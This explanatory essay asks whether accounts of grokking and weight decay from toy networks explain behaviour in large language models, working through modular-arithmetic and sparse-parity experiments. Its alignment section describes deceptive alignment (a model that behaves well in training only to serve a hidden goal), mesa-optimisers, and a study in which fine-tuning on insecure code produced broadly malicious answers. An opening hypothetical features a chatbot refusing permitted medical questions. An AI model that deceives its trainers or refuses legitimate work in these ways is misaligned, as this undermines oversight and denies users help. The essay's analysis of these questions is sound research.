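# Do regularisation explanations from toy models hold for large language models?

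## What a regularisation explanation claims, and the training runs it must fit

Regularisation means anything in a training procedure that favours some solutions over others for reasons other than how well they fit the training data. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Many settings of the weights give nearly the same loss. The most common regulariser, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so weights stay large only if reducing the loss keeps enlarging them. Engineers traditionally use it because it tends to improve performance on examples outside the training set.

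In very small networks, weight decay can also determine which of two different algorithms the network learns. The standard case is grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Some writers have applied this explanation to large language models. It is most tempting for behaviours that make a model do worse in training, because those seem to need a special explanation.

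Suppose a company trains a chatbot with a reward for each complete answer to a medical question, and the finished model still refuses a few of them, losing reward each time. Somebody suggests that regularisation favoured the refusals because a general habit of caution is simpler to implement than one with an exception for medicine. This is a regularisation explanation, meaning that the model has the behaviour because a regulariser favours the solution containing it, and not because the behaviour improves the training objective (the quantity that training optimises, here the reward). The suggestion sounds plausible, but nobody can test it until the person making it says which regulariser favours the solution and by how much.

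### Breaking a tie and paying a price

The textbook form of weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, L(θ) is the training loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights (the squared norm), and λ sets the strength of weight decay. People who say that regularisation favoured a behaviour can mean two different things.

The weak claim applies when two solutions have equal training loss. If solution A, which contains the behaviour, has a smaller norm than solution B, which lacks it, then any λ above zero gives A the lower total loss. The size of λ still affects how long training takes to reach A.

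The strong claim is about a trade-off. A has the higher training loss, and its smaller penalty makes up for that. Comparing the two totals shows that A can only come out ahead if

L(A) − L(B) ≤ (λ/2)(‖B‖² − ‖A‖²)

The extra loss on the left, ΔL, can't exceed half of λ times the reduction in squared norm. With λ at 0.0001, a behaviour that raises the average loss by 0.05 must reduce the squared norm by at least 1,000. Rare behaviours need a much smaller reduction, because L is an average over all the training data. A behaviour that raises the loss by 1 on only one example in 10,000 needs a reduction of at least 2.

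The bound compares finished solutions, and a real run may stop before reaching either. The chatbot may refuse medical questions simply because it refused them before and hasn't trained long enough to stop, an explanation that involves no regulariser. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, also doesn't minimise exactly this sum, because it shrinks the weights in a separate operation. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay plays a different role in modern networks from the one in classical learning theory. Still, the inequality shows what sort of number the strong claim requires.

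The best-known toy result supports something close to the weak claim. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) study networks that contain two circuits (internal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs), one memorising and one generalising. Either circuit can get every training example right, but their losses can still differ, because a network can always lower its loss a little further by giving correct answers with more confidence. On their account, the generalising circuit produces that confidence with smaller weights, so switching to it lowers both the training loss and the penalty. Grokking is therefore not a case of a network giving up training performance for simplicity, and it can't serve as a precedent for the chatbot's refusals, which do worsen training performance, without further argument.

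### Penalties, biases and caps

Weight decay is an explicit regulariser, meaning one that an engineer deliberately adds to the training procedure and can adjust. Another that matters for chatbots is the KL penalty, which developers often add when they train a language model on rewards. It penalises the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The trade-off works as it does for weight decay: a penalty of strength β can favour a behaviour only if the reward it loses is at most β times the KL divergence it saves. But the KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, so it penalises a simple new habit and not an intricate old one.

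Other preferences, called implicit biases, come from the optimiser, the random starting weights or the architecture, with no penalty term. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives the example of an image classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. Colour and form fit the training data equally well, but when the colours are swapped at test time, the network classifies by colour, even though the loss contains no penalty on form. An implicit bias can decide between equally good fits just as a penalty can, but it has no λ to put into the inequality above, so claims about it are harder to state precisely.

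A limit on what training can change also works somewhat like a penalty, and it is the basis of one of the few regularisation explanations that anyone has tested on a large model. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) suspected their fine-tuning method, LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. Cundy reasoned that when the add-on has little capacity for a new skill, the easiest way to produce insecure code may be to amplify a malicious persona that the model already contains.

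If so, broad misalignment should be rare at very low ranks, where the model has too little capacity to learn anything, peak somewhere in the middle, and fall again at high ranks. Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. On average, misalignment peaked around rank 50. The result is fragile, as he points out. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, two of the test questions produced most of the effect, and significant misalignment remained at high ranks, where the limit on rank should have little effect. The work is still a useful example to follow because the hypothesis specifies a constraint and predicts the effect of varying it.

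### Three kinds of training run

The toy results come from training runs very unlike a chatbot's. A favourite toy task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock face. Google's PAIR research group uses 67 as the fixed number in its introduction to the subject. It randomly splits all the possible pairs into a training set and a test set, which the network never learns from. A public reproduction, *Grokking on modular addition*, uses 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. It trains on 30% of them, or about 3,800, for 40,000 epochs (complete passes through the training set), which takes about 21 minutes on a single graphics processor. Some toy runs last much longer, and Varma and colleagues report several that stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs.

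Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage in making a language model. The model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and learns to predict each next one. It normally makes about one pass through the data, so most passages appear only once. Its loss stays well above zero to the end, since nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It starts from the pretrained weights and is short, often hundreds or thousands of steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers, and the training objective is the loss on those demonstrations. Training may repeat the demonstrations a few times. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards them, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The prompts may repeat,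 but the answers keep changing as the model changes.

### What has to carry over

A finding has external validity if it holds outside the setting that produced it. For a mechanism, the sensible test is whether the new setting has the conditions the mechanism needs. Finding a similar-looking curve there is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the mechanism applies.

Matching the shape of a training curve isn't enough to confirm an explanation, because different causes can produce the same curve. Researchers have seen grokking in networks trained without any weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation, so a late jump in test accuracy doesn't by itself show that weight decay caused it. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) also note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking can look much more dramatic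 in plots of accuracy than in plots of loss.

Weight decay can favour one solution over another without producing the delayed curve. In a small simulation, Varma and colleagues let the memorising and generalising solutions develop at equal speed. Test loss then fell along with training loss, without a delay, though weight decay still favoured the solution that needed smaller weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar class grokking as an edge case and no practical concern in training frontier models. They may well be right about the delayed curve, but weight decay could still favour some solutions over others in runs that show no delay.

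So the thing to check is the conditions. The toy explanation relies on four:

- There has to be enough cumulative decay. This is the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient, summed over all steps, and a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by e to the minus this number. At a total of 5 less than 1% of such a weight remains, while at 0.01 it has lost only about 1%, and weight decay has hardly begun to clear anything away.
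- The dataset has to be fixed, and training has to repeat it. Memorising pays only if the same examples come back, and without a memorising solution in the running the toy contest doesn't take place.
- The network has to fit its training data almost perfectly, because only then are the rival solutions level and the choice left to the regulariser. Varma and colleagues expect their ideas to extend to realistic settings, but they concede that efficiency, their measure of what a circuit costs, is less well defined where circuits don't reach perfect training accuracy.
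- The penalty has to measure the kind of complexity that the explanation talks about.

The last condition is easy to overlook because "simple" can mean several things. The squared norm of the weights doesn't directly measure how simple a function is. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the function unchanged but generally changes the norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) reports grokking with other penalties too, such as one that favours sparse weights, provided that a solution with the property the penalty favours exists and generalises. An argument that a blanket refusal is "simpler" therefore has to show that weight decay, or another regulariser in the run, penalises it less than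 the alternatives.

The consequences depend on which condition fails. If training never fits the data closely, the tie that the weak claim relies on disappears, but the strong claim may still hold, depending on the sizes of the terms in the inequality. If the cumulative decay is negligible, weight decay can't be the cause under either claim, and a regularisation explanation would have to rely on another penalty or on implicit bias.

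### The inference in alignment writing

Some arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, apply explanations from toy networks to large models. One of the most explicit is *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous orthonormal. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it on.

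The post starts with an agent that has learned a complicated optimal policy through reinforcement learning by memorising the best action for every situation in training, and then continues to train. A circuit that detects regularities and plans can be much simpler than a long list of memorised actions. Suppose such a circuit finds the right action in some set of situations. If the memorised actions for that set are more complex than the circuit plus a description of when to use it, replacing them with the circuit makes the network simpler and keeps the policy optimal. A better planner matches the policy in more situations, so it replaces more of the memorised actions. Only this match matters, so the planner's preferences about anything outside training are arbitrary.

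This is the weak claim in pure form, because behaviour in training stays the same and simplicity determines which algorithm the network ends up with. It also assumes two of the conditions, since the agent has memorised its policy and plays it perfectly. But the post describes a different case as more dangerous, where the planner appears before any overfitting and substantially improves performance on its task. That case may be worth worrying about, but it hardly needs a regulariser, because ordinary training strengthens whatever improves performance. Evidence from grokking is much more relevant to the first case than to the second. To connect the two, the post relies on speculation by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who had reverse-engineered a grokked network, that smooth loss curves in large models may be the sum of many small grokking events.

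In a reply under the post, the commenter LawrenceC denies that the grokking work supplies a mechanism, because the set-ups that produce grokking are "materially different" from the training of language models. He still thinks that simple, generalising solutions often exist but need many parts of a network to line up, and that both explicit regularisation and implicit bias favour them once there is enough data. This seems the better reading of the evidence, though it gives up most of what made the original argument specific. It doesn't establish how strongly training favours simple solutions, or whether a planner with goals of its own counts as simple.

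Hubinger uses grokking more cautiously, in an argument about deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model looks the same in training as an honestly aligned one, so inductive bias (everything that decides between solutions that fit equally well) determines which of them training produces. He cites grokking as evidence that training tends to end at the same simple solution whatever path it takes. He also cites evidence against this, including fine-tuned copies of one language model that did equally well on their training task but generalised quite differently, and he leans only slightly towards the view that the path doesn't matter.

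In *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, Quintin Pope (2022) treated grokking as a clue to how effective learning systems work in general, possibly including future AI. He had changed his mind by 2023, when, as Jeffares and van der Schaar record, he was warning that results from such simplified domains might be biased and fail to generalise to realistic ones.

In the forum discussion of *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a reader asked what would happen with more parameters. One of the researchers replied that they hadn't investigated this. He predicted fairly confidently that there would mostly be no major qualitative changes, though quantities such as the amount of data needed could shift. He added that their attempts at quantitative predictions had fallen "pretty flat" even in the small networks they studied.

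## How weight decay favours generalisation in modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic suits this research because the whole problem fits in one table with an entry for every pair of numbers below the modulus (the fixed divisor). The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4. The network must either learn this from how the symbols combine or memorise each entry separately.

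In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered delayed generalisation on tables like this one, using small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. Until about step 100,000 it showed very little sign of generalising, and its loss on the held-out entries got worse for most of that time. It needed close to a million steps to get nearly all the held-out entries right.

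The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. With plenty of training entries, the training and test curves stay close together. On the table for permutations of five objects, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On a few operations, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks trained on up to 95% of the table only memorised the training entries.

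Power and colleagues also compared several regularisers. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Adding noise to the training process also helped. Shrinking the weights towards their random starting values helped too, but less than shrinking them towards zero. They point out that a preference for small weights can therefore explain only part of the benefit.

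### The algorithm behind the curve

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 computes its answers. The network is a single-layer transformer trained on a random 30% of the addition table. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, so weight decay removed 0.1% of every weight at each step, a cumulative decay of 40 over the whole run. Each step used the entire training set, so one step was one epoch. The network memorised its training data quickly and generalised after about 10,000 of its 40,000 epochs.

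This network has no normalisation layers, which are standard in language models. A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, which largely cancels the effect of enlarging the weights before it. Without these layers, larger weights produce larger outputs, and the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking relies on this link.

The algorithm treats addition as rotation. On a dial with 113 marks, turning the hand by a marks and then by b marks leaves it at a + b, and the remainder takes care of itself because the hand goes round. The network does this in three steps:

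1. Its first layer turns a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into the corresponding pair. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. The middle of the network combines the pairs using the addition formulas from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layers give every candidate answer c a logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The logit is a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), which reach their maximum of 1 when c is correct.

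One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies. When they deleted those five from its output, the network did no better than guessing. Deleting everything else instead cut the test loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

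Two measures based on the known algorithm tracked its growth before it affected test accuracy. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the output, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised answers and made no use of the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built the algorithm. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised answers disappeared and stopped interfering with the algorithm the network had already learned. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually while the algorithm was forming and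 sharply while the memorised answers were disappearing.

### Removing the decay and changing the data

Switching off weight decay gives better evidence that it is responsible for grokking than seeing the weight norm fall at the right moment. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, it didn't grok. Excluded loss didn't rise either, so the network apparently never formed the generalising circuit.

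They also report that weaker decay slows grokking, both in the main text and in the caption of the accompanying plot. The printed epoch counts can't be right, because they show the opposite: about 3,000 epochs at λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at λ = 1 and 20,000 at λ = 3. The first and last counts are probably swapped.

Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, can also produce grokking. It did so in all three runs when that share was 20% or 50%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never produced it. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the trigonometric algorithm needs to spread it over many. If they are right, "regularisation favours the simpler solution" is too vague even for modular addition, because two common regularisers favour different kinds of solution.

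The amount of data mattered as much as the decay. With 10% or 20% of the table, the network hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30–50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised straight away. On three other small tasks, grokking occurred only when training repeated the same examples. When a network was trained on five-digit addition with freshly drawn pairs at every step, pairs almost never recurred, and its training and test losses fell together. A network restricted to 700 examples memorised them first and generalised later.

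### Why memorising costs more

These experiments establish that weight decay helps the general rule to win, but not why. Varma and colleagues propose that the reason is efficiency, which they define as the size of the logit that a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. They argue that grokking occurs when a generalising circuit and a memorising circuit both fit the training data, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly.

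Larger logits make correct answers more confident and so lower the loss, but they generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training settles where these two effects balance. If both circuits produce the same logits on the training data, the training loss depends only on the sum of their outputs, so the network can rely more on one circuit and less on the other without raising that loss. Relying more on the circuit that needs smaller weights to produce the same logits lowers the weight decay penalty.

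Suppose the two circuits together give the right answer a logit of 10 on every training example. The generalising circuit supplies g of this and the memorising circuit supplies m. For the same logit the memorising circuit needs twice the norm, and so four times the squared norm. Weight decay then favours the split that minimises

g² + 4m², where g + m = 10

The penalty is smallest when moving a little more from one circuit to the other leaves it unchanged. This requires 2g = 8m, so g = 8 and m = 2, and the penalty is 64 + 16 = 80. With memorising alone, it would be 400.

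Generalising alone would incur a weight penalty of 100, so the solution with the smallest penalty keeps some memorising. The penalty grows with the square of a circuit's contribution, so a small contribution from any circuit adds very little to it. The remaining memorising does little harm. On a test example, the memorising circuit adds 2 to a wrong answer, while the generalising circuit adds 8 to the right one. If the other 111 answers get 0, the network still assigns the right answer a probability of about 96%. Varma and colleagues prove that whether both circuits remain depends on how output grows with weight size. In the example, doubling a circuit's weights doubles its output, and both remain. In their model of deeper networks, where doubling the weights multiplies the output by four or more, the most efficient circuit produces all the output.

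Going from pure memorising to the 8–2 split reduces the squared norm by 320. With λ = 0.0001, this lowers the weight decay penalty by (0.0001/2) × 320 = 0.016 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). If the generalising solution raised the average training loss by 0.02 nats, weight decay of this strength couldn't make up for it.

The strength of the decay, λ, does not affect the split. Since λ multiplies the whole penalty, the best split of a logit of 10 is 8 and 2 whether λ is 0.0001 or 1. A stronger penalty would only reduce the total logit.

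The factor of 4 was an assumption, and Varma and colleagues argue that the real factor depends on the size of the training set. When an example is added to the training set, the network needs larger weights only if it gets that example wrong. A generalising circuit gets nearly all new examples right and a memorising circuit hardly any, so more data increases the weights needed for memorising but not for generalising.

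With only a handful of examples, memorising should be more efficient than generalising. The two circuits are equally efficient at an intermediate size, called the critical dataset size. In the worked example, the factor of 4 would drop to 1 at that size, and the best split would be 5 and 5. With an even smaller training set and a factor of ¼, the best split would be 2 and 8 in favour of memorising.

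To check the logic, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed lookup tables, where training could change only how strongly each one contributed. With all three ingredients, the simulation reproduced the grokking curve. When they made the generalising table the less efficient one, test loss never fell. The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient, but not whether real networks contain them.

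### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this account and tested them, mostly on addition modulo 113. They first measured efficiency directly. Some networks could only memorise, because their training labels were random. Others were trained on large datasets so that they would generalise, and the researchers checked that the trigonometric algorithm produced over 95% of their output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logit, while the generalising networks needed the same norm at every size. Efficiency also varied widely with the random starting weights, and at the extremes some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

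Their second prediction was that a network should lose the rule if its training set shrinks below the critical size, an effect they call ungrokking. They trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full table, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Neural networks often forget old skills when they learn new ones, but these networks went back to memorising even though every remaining example was consistent with the correct algorithm they had already learned.

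Third, the strength of the decay should not affect where this happens, just as λ dropped out of the worked example. Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiment at several strengths, and the curves of final accuracy against dataset size were almost identical. The same was true for most of nine further tasks. This gives some support to the weak claim when λ is small, provided training lasts long enough.

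An experiment by Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this. With a modulus of 53, their network never generalised at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They speculate that such a small table is easy to memorise, so stronger decay is needed to favour the rule. If Varma and colleagues are right, stronger decay can make the network generalise sooner but can't change which solution it favours, and the runs at λ = 1 may have been too short. Nobody can tell which explanation is correct without longer runs.

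The fourth prediction concerns training sets close to the critical size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage. A network trained on such a set might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and reach only middling test accuracy, long after fitting its training data. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and one of these settled at 83% test accuracy.

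Semi-grokking is the weakest of the four results. The theory allows it but doesn't strictly imply it, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more time. One run they followed in detail stayed near 55% test accuracy for about 10 million epochs, then jumped to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped, perhaps because a more efficient generalising circuit had formed. Much later its test loss rose again, and they don't know why.

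The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. A network that began with random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule still had about 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000. For this reason Varma and colleagues call the critical size an "oversimplified concept". In related runs on small datasets, networks that started from the generalising solution also ended with lower training loss than those that started from random weights. The penalty may well favour one solution, but training won't necessarily find it from every starting point.

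### Grokking without weight decay

This explanation relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues produced their famous million-step curve without it. They used weight decay in most of their experiments and left it out of this one to show how late generalisation can begin. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking at λ = 0, but their standard run lasted only 40,000 steps. Their training also lacked the noise that comes from using a random part of the data at each step. The two findings are compatible if grokking without weight decay is possible but very slow.

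To account for such runs, Varma and colleagues speculate that at least one other effect favours the generalising circuit, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, and that the speed of the change depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows as λ falls but still happens when λ is zero. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the theory somewhat, because nobody has measured the other effect in these networks as Varma and colleagues measured efficiency.

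In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues put more emphasis on how a network begins its training. They distinguish two modes of learning. In the lazy mode, the network fits the data using its initial features, which hardly change. In the rich mode, it learns new features that suit the task. They argue that grokking happens when a network starts out lazy and fits the training data before it has learned the features it needs to generalise. They demonstrate this in a two-layer network trained with ordinary gradient descent and no weight decay, so a penalty on the weight norm can't explain the delay in generalisation there.

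Lyu, Jin and colleagues prove in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) that certain networks with large starting weights and a small amount of weight decay stay near a lazy solution for a long time, then move abruptly to one with a small norm. An implicit bias determines the first solution and weight decay contributes to the second, so the two can act one after the other in a single run. Large starting weights also play a part in *Omnigrok* (2022), which reports weaker forms of grokking on images, text and molecules.

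Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues suggest a more mundane role for weight decay in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). After a network has fitted its training data, gradient descent mostly scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Eventually the logits become so large that rounding errors reduce the gradient to zero, and learning stops before the network can generalise. When they corrected the numerical problem, networks grokked without any regularisation. If this is right, some experiments in which grokking failed at λ = 0 show only that weight decay prevents a rounding problem, not that networks need the penalty to learn the general rule.

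Nanda and colleagues also had problems with rounding. Computing the loss at lower precision turned many gradients into zeros and caused slingshots, bursts of instability that some researchers regard as a cause of grokking. Many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots can't be necessary for grokking when weight decay is present. They may act as a regulariser in runs without weight decay.

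Generalisation without weight decay may also not last. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits with λ = 0 for about 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps, even though the weight norm grew throughout, and then collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. They describe this as a fall to chance level, but the run they plot fell to about 50%, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. They report a similar collapse on modular addition.

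The collapse differs from ungrokking because the training set stayed the same. The digit network lost less accuracy with weight decay on. So the experiment counts against the idea that a network must reduce its norm to generalise, but it also suggests that weight decay helps a network keep a general solution.

### How much decay is enough

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied the strength of weight decay, λ, on addition modulo 97, with 20% of the addition table as training data. Unlike the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, theirs has normalisation layers, but it still grokked. For each value of λ, they trained three transformers with AdamW for up to 400,000 steps and measured the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

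| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| 5.0 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

At low values of λ, weaker decay clearly delays generalisation, and at λ = 0.01 generalisation had not occurred by the end of the run. Above 0.5 there is no reliable trend. When Manir and Rupa trained five transformers at λ = 1 and five at λ = 5, both groups took an average of 50,800 steps to generalise, even though λ = 5 appears fastest in the table.

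They conclude that grokking needs a narrow "Goldilocks" range of weight decay. This describes their plain feed-forward network, trained with a simpler optimiser (stochastic gradient descent), better than their transformer, which grokked at every value from 0.1 up to the highest they tried. The feed-forward network grokked in all three runs at each value from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the average delay fell from 220,000 steps at the lowest value to about 25,000 at the highest. At 0.002 it couldn't even memorise its training data within 60,000 steps.

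In that last failure, weight decay made the network worse at its training objective, as the strong claim requires. But the example is crude, because the penalty prevented the network from fitting the training set as a whole rather than selecting one behaviour that hurt training performance and leaving the rest intact.

Manir and Rupa also propose that grokking begins when the weights shrink to a typical size. In five networks of the same width, they found a typical weight of about 0.022 when the network generalised, but each figure comes from a single run, and a narrower network grokked at about 0.07. Prakash and Martin's digit network generalised while its weights were growing, so such a threshold can't hold for grokking in general.

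### Circuits in a realistic network

Varma and colleagues point to a possible example outside modular arithmetic, in concurrent work by Singh and colleagues on transformers that learn to pick up patterns from their input text. This ability stayed strong with weight decay, but without weight decay it later gave way to answers stored in the weights. Varma and colleagues suggest that the circuit for picking up patterns is more efficient once there is enough data, but they didn't measure efficiency in those networks.

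Parameter norm is also only one of the constraints on a network. Circuits compete for limited space in the layers they share, and they can interfere with one another. A circuit with small weights could still hinder the network if it takes up space that many other circuits need, and the efficiency measure doesn't account for this.

The sharp transition in modular addition also requires two distinct clusters of circuits, with nothing between them. One cluster is efficient and general but slow to develop, while the other is inefficient and memorising but quick to develop. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in efficiency and speed of development. A network could, for example, learn a rule that covers most cases and memorise the exceptions, then improve the rule and memorise fewer exceptions. It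 would generalise gradually, without a long plateau or a sudden jump.

The difficulty with measuring efficiency affects the preference itself as well as the shape of the curve. In the worked example, g and m could replace each other because both circuits gave the same logits on every training example. In a language model, no circuit gets all the training data right by itself. A circuit for arithmetic, for example, contributes nothing to a sentence about the weather. Moving weight from one circuit to another therefore changes the training loss as well as the norm. Working out which circuits weight decay favours requires knowing how much each one reduces the loss, and on which examples.

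## What regularisation does in sparse parity and toy superposition models

Sparse parity is a toy task in which a network must find a few relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones. Each input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the numbers in a secret set of k positions. Suppose n is 6 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4. The input (−1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1) then has the label (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1. Changing the sign in position 3 flips the label, but changing it in position 2 does not. Researchers call the task (n, k)-sparse parity when k is much smaller than n.

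With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible sets of secret positions, and about 20 random examples are usually enough to rule out all the wrong ones. The difficulty is in the search, because a guess with two of the three positions right still predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, the same as chance.

### Finding the rule from fresh examples

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) asked how ordinary gradient descent performs this search. They trained fifteen kinds of small network on strings of up to 30 numbers with up to four secret positions, drawing fresh random examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, every kind of network solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of attempts. In most cases, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply.

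Two results suggest that training was not a random search that eventually got lucky, although such a search could produce a similar curve. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that began with the same weights also tended to finish at about the same time, even when they received different examples.

Their explanation is that the gradient contains information about the secret positions from the first step. In a small version of one of their examples, n is 5, the secret positions are 1 and 2, and a single ReLU neuron has five weights all equal to 1. Training pushes its output up when the label is +1 and down when the label is −1. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the first step raises the weights on positions 1 and 2 by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. One such neuron can't compute the parity,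 so accuracy doesn't yet reflect this change, but over many steps a wider network can amplify such differences until it finds the right positions.

This mechanism doesn't need a penalty. Barak and colleagues don't list weight decay among the settings of their fresh-data experiments. Their theorem for ordinary two-layer networks allows weight decay, but they also prove that gradient descent learns the rule in a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions together, and the training procedure in that proof has no decay term.

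The networks could learn the rule even when Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the labels at random. No network can fit fresh random labels, so this kind of learning can't require a close fit to the training data either. The explanation that weight decay favours one of two circuits does require a close fit, because it assumes that both circuits fit the data.

Weight decay did matter when networks trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples. With stronger decay, they found the rule from smaller training sets, until the decay was so strong that they couldn't train at all. At intermediate dataset sizes, the networks grokked.

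### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied which neurons mattered in networks of this second kind. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on a fixed set of 1,000 examples of (40, 3)-parity, mostly with λ = 0.01. They then removed neurons, starting with the smallest, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same.

Early in training, the predictions depended on a large share of the neurons. When test accuracy jumped, the number needed fell by orders of magnitude, and the five runs ended with predictions that depended on 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Three secret positions allow eight combinations of signs, so a network can compute the parity with eight neurons, one for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also found a design that needs only six, and they speculate that their networks learned one of these two designs.

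Just before the jump, the norms of the few winning neurons grew rapidly while the others slowly shrank, which the total weight norm doesn't show. Weight decay can't make a neuron grow, so the growth must have come from the gradient. As decay weakened the old solution, the training loss probably began to rise again, and the gradient then strengthened the neurons that could lower it with the least added weight.

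In at least one task, the old solution did more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues also trained a transformer on modular addition, and before grokking it got a + b right if the training set contained b + a, so it had already learned that order doesn't matter. On division, where order does matter, test accuracy stayed near zero until the network grokked.

None of the five parity runs found the smallest solution, which uses only four neurons. This doesn't necessarily mean that training failed to find what weight decay favours. Weight decay penalises the squared weights, not the number of neurons, so even in this toy task a sparser network can have a larger penalty. The four-neuron network in the paper has a squared norm of 18 after the most favourable rescaling of its weights, while eight neurons, one for each combination of signs, can produce the same outputs with a squared norm of 16.

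Merrill and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay. They saw the same pattern at λ = 0.001, but they report no run without weight decay. The attribution is still plausible because they used the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network gets right with a score of at least 1. Once every training example reaches that score, the gradient of the loss is exactly zero. Without weight decay, the weights would then stop changing, and a network that had reached that point by memorising would never switch.

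This also makes the experiment a poor model of pretraining, where the cross-entropy loss stays well above zero and its gradient always acts on the weights alongside weight decay.

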